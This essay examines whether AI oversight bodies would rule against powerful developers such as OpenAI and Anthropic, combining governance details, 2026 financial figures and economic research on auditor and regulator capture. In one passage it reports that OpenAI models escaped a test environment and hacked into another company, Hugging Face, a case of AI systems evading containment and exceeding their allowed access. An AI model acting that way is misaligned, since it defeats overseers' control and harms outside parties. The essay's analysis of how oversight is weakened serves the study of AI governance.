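# Will AI oversight bodies rule against powerful developers?

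## Establish what the body can decide, and against whom

An AI oversight body is any person or group, inside or outside an AI developer, whose job is to check the developer's conduct and who can report on it, constrain it or stop it. The term covers safety teams, board committees, outside testers, auditors, regulators and courts. Developers and governments have set up many such bodies on the assumption that a developer may want to release something unsafe, and that someone else should be able to refuse permission. Would such a body refuse a developer that is rich, hard to replace or politically well connected, and would the refusal hold?

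The history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives reason to doubt that an oversight body's legal powers are enough to predict whether its decisions will stand. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Two years earlier, OpenAI's board used a greater power when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within five days. Anyone judging a particular body needs to find out what it can order, who can reverse the order, and how powerful the developer is.

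### Nine kinds of body

The entries below describe the usual arrangement. A particular charter or statute may depart from it.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it can order | Who can undo the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Management | The developer | Usually nothing; it advises, unless company policy gives it a veto | The chief executive |
| Board committee | The board | The developer | Safety measures, and in some companies a halt to a release | The full board, or whoever elects the board |
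| Controlling nonprofit or trust | Often its own sitting members | Often the developer, or assets tied to it | The election and removal of directors | Shareholders, where the charter allows it; a court |
| Contracted evaluator | The developer | Usually the developer | Nothing; it reports, if the contract lets it | The developer, by withholding access or consent to publish |
| Required auditor | The developer, from eligible firms, or a public body | Usually the developer | Nothing directly; a bad opinion may have legal consequences | The regulator that receives the opinion |
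| Government testing institute | Ministers or officials | Taxpayers | Usually nothing; it tests and recommends | Its parent department; the developer, where access is voluntary |
| Regulator | The government, sometimes with the legislature | Taxpayers or industry fees | Disclosure, corrections, fines or withdrawal, as the statute allows | A court, the legislature, sometimes the executive |
| Attorney general | Voters in California and Delaware; elsewhere often the executive | Taxpayers | Answers to a subpoena; further terms only by settlement or through a court | A court, or a successor who drops the case |
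| Court | The executive, the legislature or voters | Taxpayers | Injunctions, damages and penalties, once somebody sues | A higher court; the legislature, for future cases |

The first five bodies all receive money from the developer in some form, and only the last three can compel a developer from outside. This is awkward because the people who see the most of a model before its release tend to be employed by the developer or under contract to it.

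Other industries have divided the work differently. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found public bodies more involved where harm to outsiders could be severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to verify. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the regimes worked, so the comparison shows only how governments allocate the job.

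Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a controlling body above the ordinary board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit kept control of the new for-profit company under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the California and Delaware agreements. It gives most weight to the one requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. To limit overlap between the two boards, the Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI one year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes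 review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangements as designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the shares at first let the trustees fill one of five board seats and were later to let them fill a majority.

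### The ladder of adverse rulings

An adverse ruling is a decision that harms the developer's interests. The mildest is a published finding, for instance that testers got past a model's safeguards. More severe are a condition (such as releasing the model only to vetted customers), then a delay, then a block on the release, and finally a penalty such as a fine or damages. This is the usual order of severity, but the size of a fine or the length of a delay can change it. Anthropic took in about $17 billion from July to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, a $10 million fine equals about eighty minutes of revenue. A three-month delay to its main model would very likely hurt more.

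A record of publishing findings does not show that a body would issue harsher rulings. Findings do the developer little harm and so give it little reason to retaliate, which leaves the body untested under pressure. Some findings even help the developer, because it can tell customers that it invites outside testers. A body may also publish findings to avoid a harsher ruling, in which case a long list of them would be a bad sign.

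Conditions need the same caution, because they often accompany permission. OpenAI gave something up in the 20 concessions, but it got its restructuring in return, and the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. This is evidence that they were willing to bargain, but much weaker evidence that they would have blocked the deal if OpenAI had refused the terms.

One of them, California's attorney general Rob Bonta, later went further. In 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit followed an attack in July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and only a court can impose a penalty. But the suit is evidence that he is willing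 to take one of the stronger actions against a developer, which the 2025 conditions could not have shown.

### Formal and effective authority

A body's formal authority is what its charter or statute lets it decide, while its effective authority is what it can decide and enforce. The two usually differ because the body needs things that someone else controls.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a developer can control when outsiders evaluate its model. A developer that selects and pays its evaluators can press them for favorable treatment. If it also sets the scope, it can rule out the important questions, and if it controls the results, it can keep them from anyone who might act on them. The fourth is access to the model, and here Anderljung and colleagues make their strongest claim, that whoever grants access holds "de-facto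 veto power" over the whole evaluation. Bodies with much stronger legal powers face the same problem, because a release committee with an undisputed right to halt a launch will not use it over a danger that nobody has told it about.

Even a subpoena may not produce information quickly. Bonta served one on OpenAI in September 2026, and when he sued, his office said the scope of the problem was still unclear because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. This is one litigant's account, but if it is accurate, an official with a statutory right to information went at least some weeks without it.

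A ruling can also be overridden, meaning that the developer, its investors, its staff or a government reverses or evades it. Some overrides are written into a company's own documents. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports the structure proposed when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. The Trust would elect a majority of the board, while the chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but he also expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right, the Trust's effective authority depends on who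 is still at the company, and it might be able to enforce a ruling in ten years that would fail this year.

Other overrides, like the one the OpenAI board faced in 2023, are not written down, so they are harder to identify in advance. The best one can do is ask who would lose from a ruling and what those people could withhold.

A body can also have more authority in practice than its formal powers give it. An evaluator that can't order anything might still delay a launch if large customers refused to buy before reading the evaluator's report.

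### Market power, political strength and expected strength

A developer has market power to the extent that it can impose costs on others because its customers, investors, staff, suppliers or auditors have few alternatives to it. Its political strength is its ability to get governments to act for it or refrain from acting against it. The two often go together, but a company could dominate its market and have little influence in government, and a company with strong rivals could still have political strength because governors don't want to lose it as an employer. Market power threatens an auditor that depends on fees, while a regulator with a public budget has more to fear from political strength.

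Size is only a rough guide to either, but outsiders can measure it. Anthropic's figures come mostly from its filings, which Observer and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) summarised. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares, and much of what the public knows about its finances came from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) collected press accounts of an investor presentation on 10 November, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) carried a later Wall Street Journal report.

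| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source; The Straits Times) | About $17 billion (reported by the company; The Straits Times) |
| Annualized revenue | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources; Hindustan Times) | About $68 billion (arithmetic: the third quarter times four) |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion (unnamed source; PYMNTS) | $567 million (PYMNTS) |
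| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, latest financing (Hindustan Times) | About $2.2 trillion on 3 December (arithmetic, explained below) |
| Customers | About 100 million paying for ChatGPT, 8.5% of weekly users (press accounts of the presentation; PYMNTS); hence about 1.2 billion weekly users (arithmetic) | Over half of the Fortune 500, each worth at least $100,000 in the year to September (Cyprus Mail) |
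| Computing commitments | Around $750 billion by the end of the decade (Hindustan Times) | $900.9 billion including leases, much of it running through 2045 (Observer) |

The comparison is loose because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Figures from unnamed sources can also be badly off. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 29 September, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, but OpenAI's chief financial officer later said on the record that the company ended September close to $50 billion in annualized revenue.

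Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares are counted. Observer's figure of $1.02 trillion, at $78 a share, covers only outstanding shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) also includes options and restricted shares, and gives $1.5 trillion at the final offer price of $83. By 3 December the share price was 45 percent above the offer price, which values the company at about $1.6 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $2.2 trillion with options and restricted shares.

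None of this proves that customers are trapped, since OpenAI's annualized revenue barely moved in October and November, after a poorly received model, and the two companies compete for the same business buyers. The case for market power looks stronger among suppliers. Oracle and Nvidia depend on OpenAI as a major customer. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the firms that put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside its public offering. A supplier that both sells to a developer and owns its shares has two reasons to object to a block.

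California is the obvious place to look for developers' political strength. Companies there raised about $366 billion in venture capital in roughly the first eight months of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic took half of it, according to GovTech's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026). AI companies as a group drew 86 percent of venture dollars, though the article doesn't make clear whether that figure covers California or the whole country. It also puts California's share of the national total at around 90 percent. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) describes the same sum as more than three times what the other 49 states raised together, which suggests a share nearer 75 percent. Income tax on stock market gains also turned the state's forecast deficit of $12.6 billion into a projected surplus of $4.5 billion. Bonta secured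 a commitment in 2025 that OpenAI would keep operating in California, so the state had an interest in the company's presence well before he sued it.

Expected strength is the market power or political strength that an oversight body thinks a developer will have later, when the developer could reward or punish it. It can matter more than present strength. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An official who made an enemy of Anthropic by ruling against it in the spring of 2025 would now face a much larger company. Investors expect more growth, valuing OpenAI at about 25 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic at about 32 times.

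Expected strength is a belief, so it can be wrong and can change quickly. OpenAI's November revenue figure was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter. In the autumn, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Explaining why a body ruled as it did therefore requires knowing the forecasts its members had when they ruled, even if those forecasts later proved wrong.

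## Estimate what a ruling would cost the body

The members of an oversight body have careers and budgets to protect, and a powerful developer can often damage both. Economists studied this problem long before AI companies existed, mostly in company auditors and government regulators. Their theories explain why an auditor might keep quiet about a client's fault, why regulated industries often get rules that suit them, and how to stop a supervisor from colluding with the company it supervises.

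### Why an auditor keeps quiet

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as judged by the market, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality. The probability is the chance of finding a fault times the chance of reporting it once found. An auditor that finds 80 percent of faults and reports half of those scores 40 percent, and perfect tests would raise that only to 50 percent. An AI evaluator with excellent tests that reported only half of its findings would have the same 50 percent limit.

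DeAngelo argued that an auditor may stay silent to protect future income from the client. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor has to learn how a new client works, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first year costs 100 and the second 70. A rival taking over in the second year would have to spend 100, so the existing auditor can charge about 100 and make 30. Auditors competing for the client foresee this and bid the first year down to 70. The winner loses 30 in the first year and recovers it only if the client stays. Economists call the later surplus a client-specific quasi-rent, and the client can take it away by changing auditors.

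The auditor's other clients, however, give it a reason to report a fault, because they may leave if they learn that it covered one up. Suppose it has 50 clients worth 30 each, and a 5 percent chance of being found out and losing the other 49. Staying silent saves 30 but puts 1,470 at risk, an expected loss of 73.5, so reporting is the better choice. An auditor with only three such clients risks 60, an expected loss of 3, so it does better by staying silent. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms are more independent, with their other clients serving as a "collateral bond" for their honesty.

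Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, because nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much as they gain experience with a client. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a fault very vague. The bigger difficulty for AI evaluators is that the bond works only if an evaluator has many clients of roughly equal value. An evaluator that depends on two or three leading developers for its income resembles the three-client auditor, however large its staff.

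Client dependence is therefore a better guide than size. It is the share of an overseer's income, access or standing that the overseen company controls, so an evaluator funded by charitable grants can still be dependent if the company controls its access or standing.

### Why regulators may side with an industry

A publicly funded regulator has no client to lose, but it answers to politicians whom a ruling could hurt. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which works mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. People now call the general pattern regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

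In Stigler's account, a favor to an industry costs each voter so little that few bother to learn about it, while the industry has a lot at stake and can offer politicians votes and money. If a politician refuses favors to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging, and the voters who gain from the refusals rarely form a coalition to defend the politician. An oversight body that blocked an AI release would probably have even fewer defenders, because the people it saved from an accident would never know they had been saved.

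Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. States set looser limits where farms owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads more blatantly, allowing a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

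This is decent evidence that economic interests shape rules, though the effect of road quality could also come from governments just protecting their highways. Stigler's similar test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, which he called "not robust". Neither test shows what a regulator does after it finds a fault in a particular company. The phrase "as a rule" is also too strong, according to a critique in ProMarket.

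His evidence also suggests that larger companies don't always have more political power. When the federal government set quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. A small AI company with allies in a legislature might likewise be harder to rule against than a large one without any.

Strict rules can help the strongest companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large established firms can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. A regulator that imposes expensive tests on every AI developer may therefore look tough while strengthening the market leader's position.

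Stigler thought preaching to commissioners about their duty was useless. He wanted to change the political support behind a commission and pay its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the companies.

### What it takes to prevent collusion

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out how large the reward for honesty has to be. Their model has a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that sets the terms but relies on the agency for information. The firm knows whether it is efficient, and the agency sometimes finds out. When it does, the agency can show Congress the proof or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't fake evidence.

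An efficient firm gains from that pretense. Congress has to offer terms that an inefficient firm could also accept, so the efficient firm can meet them with less effort and keep the difference. The extra profit is the firm's stake in the agency's silence, and it can offer the agency a share. But a favor worth one dollar to the agency costs the firm more than a dollar, because a bribe risks prosecution and officials value a lavish dinner at less than its price. If the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar of value, the agency tells the truth when

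(1 + λ) × (its income if it reports − its income if it stays silent) > the firm's stake.

If the stake is 100 and each dollar of favors costs the firm two dollars, the agency must gain more than 50 extra from being honest. Congress can meet this condition by paying more for honest reports. Laws that make favors riskier raise λ, which reduces the reward needed. In the model, Congress can also reduce the stake by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. This sacrifices some efficiency but leaves the firm less profit to protect by hiding information. An AI release committee might achieve something similar by approving a model for a small group of users first, so that no single decision puts the whole launch at stake.

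In the model, it also matters whether a company is indispensable. If Congress can do without an inefficient firm, it can refuse to deal with one. An efficient firm then gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so in the simplest version of the model it has no reason to buy the agency's silence. Congress can't refuse when it needs production to continue whatever the firm's costs. A government that believes it can't do without a particular AI developer has, in effect, also given up the option to refuse.

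A company has an advantage when it wants information kept secret, because the agency's only discretion is to withhold what it knows. Laffont and Tirole kept this result in the published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). The result also means that opposing lobbies may not offset each other. In one of their examples, environmentalists want less production because it pollutes, and production falls when Congress doesn't know the firm's costs. The environmentalists and the firm therefore both gain when the agency withholds this information, and better organized environmentalists raise the firm's profit if Congress can't shut it down.

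The model's biggest weakness here is its assumption of a benevolent Congress, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. They note that Congress can punish an agency by cutting its budget, reorganizing or abolishing it, or holding embarrassing investigations. In the model, these powers help keep the agency honest, but a developer with enough political strength could get Congress to use them to punish an agency for being honest.

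### Put the costs and benefits together

The inequality below, which none of these authors proposed, combines simplified versions of their theories with the danger of an override.

Suppose a body has found a fault in a model and must either rule against the developer or let the release pass. If it rules against the developer, the ruling stands and averts harm with probability p, a benefit the body values at H. Otherwise the developer or its allies override the ruling, and the body loses O, perhaps in credibility. Whether or not the ruling stands, they retaliate with probability r, and the body then loses L. If the body lets the release pass, its mistake comes to light with probability d, and it then loses F, for instance through lawsuits or dismissals.

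Ruling is therefore worth pH − (1 − p)O − rL to the body, and passing the release is worth −dF. The body rules when

**pH + dF > rL + (1 − p)O**

DeAngelo's collateral bond corresponds to dF, while rL covers the lost client income she describes and retaliation by Stigler's ten industries. H accounts for overseers who care about the harm itself, so it would be zero for a purely selfish body. All amounts are in the same arbitrary unit, and the numbers in the table are invented.

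| | Weak developer | Strong developer | Strong developer, independent funding | Strong developer, legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the ruling stands | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| H, harm averted | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| d, chance a wrongful pass comes to light | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| F, cost to the body if it does | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| r, chance of retaliation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
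| L, loss from retaliation | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| O, cost of an override | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| pH + dF | 12 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| rL + (1 − p)O | 2.5 | 21 | 9 | 16 |
| Result | Rules | Lets it pass | Rules | Rules |

Against the weak developer, the body's reasons to rule total 12 and its reasons to hold back total 2.5. Against the strong developer, the reasons to rule still total 12, but expected retaliation counts 14 against ruling and the risk of an override counts another 7. The body therefore lets the release pass, even though it has found the fault and thinks the harm would be twice as large.

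Nobody can measure H or O precisely for a real body, so the break-even points are more useful than the totals. With the other numbers unchanged, the body would rule against the strong developer if the chance of retaliation fell below 25 percent, or if the chance of the ruling standing rose above 60 percent. Someone assessing a real body could try to judge whether it is above or below one of these points without knowing the exact figure.

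### Include what the developer may become

L depends on how strong the body expects the developer to become. In the example, the body would lose 4 from retaliation if the developer stayed as it is today, and 36 if the developer came to dominate the industry. The body thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so L is their average, 20.

If the body considered only today's developer, L would be 4. The costs of ruling would fall from 21 to 9.8, below the benefits of 12, so the body would rule. In this example, then, the body doesn't rule because of what the developer might become. A 10 percent chance of dominance, well short of even odds, would be just enough to deter it. A developer might therefore gain protection from its overseers without threatening anyone, merely by convincing them that it could become dominant.

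The calculation gives a loss in ten years the same weight as a loss tomorrow. An official close to retirement would probably care much less about the later loss, while a young researcher who hopes for a career in the industry might care more about it than about anything the developer could do this year. So it makes sense to estimate L separately for each person with a vote.

### Two repairs

Suppose first that the body receives independent funding, such as a levy that the developer can't withhold. If this cuts the chance of retaliation to 10 percent, the right-hand side falls to 9 and the body rules, even though its ruling has only a 30 percent chance of standing. Most of the 9 comes from the likely override, which funding doesn't prevent. A public budget may protect the body less than this example suggests if the developer influences the legislature that sets it.

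The alternative is to give the ruling legal force, so that a developer that ignored it would be taken to court. If that raises p to 0.8, the benefits rise to 22 and the costs fall to 16, so the body rules even though retaliation is as likely as before. Developers might well retaliate more often against rulings they can't escape, but in this example the body would still rule unless retaliation were certain.

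The better fix depends on what the body fears would follow a ruling. An evaluator whose only power is to publish may gain most from secure funding and access. A board committee that management would ignore needs its rulings to have legal force, and paying its members from another source would make little difference.

### Strength works both ways

A developer's strength also gives an overseer stronger reasons to rule against it, so it doesn't follow that overseers always go easier on stronger developers. A fault in a product with a billion users can do more harm than the same fault in an obscure one, which raises H. More journalists, researchers and customers examine a famous company, so a wrongful pass is more likely to be discovered, which raises d. The scandal would also do more damage to the overseer that had missed or hidden the fault, which raises F. The effect on d is the least certain,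 because a strong developer may also be better at keeping evidence from outsiders.

The totals for the first two developers are both 12 only because the strong developer's ability to override rulings cancels these effects. If rulings against the strong developer stood as reliably as those against the weak one, with p at 0.9, the body would have reasons worth 24 to rule and 15 to hold back. With both repairs (p at 0.8 and r at 0.1), the figures would be 22 and 4. That margin of 18 is nearly twice the margin of 9.5 against the weak developer. A well-protected body could therefore be harsher on strong developers than on weak ones. Evidence that an overseer has punished a strong developer doesn't refute the theory by itself, since one would also need to know how well protected the overseer was. The long record of auditors and credit raters provides evidence of how large these effects are in practice.

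### What the inequality leaves out

The calculation assumes the body has found a fault, but a real body is often unsure whether there is one. If the body with legal force is only 60 percent confident, its expected benefits fall from 22 to 13.2 while its costs remain 16, so it lets the release pass. It would need to be about 73 percent sure before ruling. A developer that can't threaten its overseers might still get its way by casting doubt on their evidence, which is easier when the developer owns most of the data.

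Conviction can have the opposite effect. Some people will report a danger whatever the consequences for themselves. Describing this as a very high value of H seems artificial, because they may not be weighing those consequences at all. Appointing such people would help, but they are hard to identify before they face the choice.

Friendship can sway overseers without any threat. Laffont and Tirole list personal relationships among the ways firms influence officials, along with money, later jobs, pressure from elected patrons and an understanding that the industry won't criticize the agency in public. Overseers who trained with the developer's staff may also agree with them about which risks matter. They could then sincerely underestimate a danger, and neither independent funding nor legal force would correct that.

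The hope of a later job is closer to a bribe, though nobody has to make an explicit offer. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that a procurement officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a model to show that a firm might prefer jobs to secret payments because, when it hires a lenient official, everyone still in the agency can see that it rewards leniency. They also find that allowing such moves only after certain kinds of report usually works better than banning them outright.

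Members of an oversight body who own shares in the developer can lose money by ruling against it, even if nobody retaliates. If a safety lead owns shares worth $2 million and a ruling that delays a launch lowers their price by 5 percent, the safety lead loses $100,000. The expected loss grows with the chance that the ruling stands, so giving rulings legal force makes this problem worse.

Finally, a body may fear that stopping a careful developer will let a careless rival get ahead. Suppose its members think a ruling would avert harm of 20 from this developer but cause harm of 15 by helping the rival. They would then value the ruling at only 5. Even for the body with legal force, the reasons to rule would total 10 and the reasons not to would total 16, so it would allow the release. The members might be right about the rival, but the developer has a strong incentive to encourage their belief,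 and doing so requires much less of the developer than retaliating would.

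## Check the estimate against overseers in other industries

An inequality with invented numbers can explain why an overseer might keep quiet, but it can't show how often real overseers do. Researchers have measured this in several industries. Pollution auditors and car inspectors were often lenient with the people who paid them, and credit rating agencies appear to have favored their largest clients. One well-known study found the opposite for accountants, who were slightly stricter with the clients that mattered most to them.

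### When a company chooses its own inspector

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities.

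To see how the existing system worked, they sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places soon after the auditors visited. The auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found 59 percent of them over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious, compared with only 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant in compliance.

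Many auditors probably never took some of the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. But the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, so auditors had little to fear from lying.

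For about half the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

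False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the experiment. These plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate readings.

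Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, and a reform that copied only the central payment might achieve much less. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, plants would still decide whom to rehire, so auditors would have a reason to seem lenient. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year later and the researchers found some non-experimental evidence that it helped on its own.

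The reform also left a good deal of dishonesty in place. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'. The reform was helped by a regulator that was willing to punish plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of them at least once in the year before the experiment. More accurate reports might have changed very little if the regulator had never acted on them.

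Each of these plants had less than about $2 million of capital invested, so an auditor had no reason to fear its influence. A company apparently doesn't have to be powerful to get a lenient audit, as long as it can hire a different auditor.

If auditors are lenient because they fear losing customers, more competition between them should make them more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 inspection stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations have to compete on other things, and drivers mostly want to pass. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the cars' model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Since 93 percent of cars passed anyway, that increase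 amounts to about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Bennett and colleagues couldn't see fraud directly, and areas with many stations may differ from areas with few in unmeasured ways. Two comparisons make competition the most likely explanation. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, showed no such increase. The effect also vanished for cars from the 2001 model year onward, for which stricter rules made it harder to pass a car by erasing its stored fault codes. For older cars, the effect was about 0.25 points per nearby rival, nearly three times the average effect.

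Stricter limits may not help if inspectors can still manipulate the test. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, examines a state that tightened its vehicle emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

### Do the largest clients get easier treatment?

Testing whether overseers give powerful clients special treatment requires comparing large clients with small ones, which studies of small factories and ordinary drivers can't do. Credit ratings allow this comparison because the companies that issue mortgage securities pay the agencies that rate those securities, and large issuers bring much more business than small ones.

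An issuer of mortgage securities pools many home loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. Some claims absorb losses first, which protects the safest claims, rated AAA. In an invented example, an issuer sells $90 million of a $100 million pool as AAA, so losses have to exceed $10 million before the AAA investors lose anything. If the rating agency lets the issuer sell $94 million as AAA, that cushion shrinks to $6 million, and the issuer earns more because investors pay more for AAA securities.

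He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, compared large and small issuers of private mortgage securities (those not backed by government-sponsored companies) from 2000 to 2006. The rating agencies gave AAA ratings to a larger share of the large issuers' deals. Better loans do not seem to explain this, because the large issuers' securities lost more value than the small issuers' when the market fell. Most of the difference came from securities issued between 2004 and 2006, at the height of the housing boom.

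*Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that during those boom years investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar ones from small issuers. Investors demand higher yields for taking more risk, so they apparently trusted the same rating less when a large issuer had paid for it.

But prices show only what investors believed, not what the agencies knew. The agencies may have honestly missed that large issuers were buying riskier loans. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite make it less likely that honest error is the whole explanation. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared one agency paid by issuers with another paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency and found that the team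 monitoring existing deals judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, so at least some of the staff could see the risks.

The evidence from accountants points the other way. *Does Size Matter* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) studied 6,747 American companies audited by 499 local offices of the Big Five accounting firms for the 1996 financial year. Even the largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of a whole firm's audit business, judging by clients' sales. But a client accounted for about 8 percent of its local office's business on average, and losing a large one could reduce the office's staff and its partners' income. If dependence on a client makes auditors lenient, that leniency should appear in the local offices' audits.

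Reynolds and Francis studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor declares substantial doubt that a company will survive another year. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, 224 received one. Companies that made up more of the local audit office's business were more likely to get a warning, after allowing for their financial health. An extra ten percentage points of the office's business raised the odds by about 13 percent (calculated from their estimate), which would take a company with an average chance from 9.2 percent to 10.2 percent. The result is shaky, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 6 percent of the time.

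They found stronger statistical evidence in accruals, the accounting entries for income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands. Managers can use these entries to make profits look better. Auditors allowed important clients less room to do so, though this effect was small too. Unusual accruals averaged 8.7 percent of a company's assets, and were about 0.4 points lower when the client accounted for ten more percentage points of the audit office's business (arithmetic).

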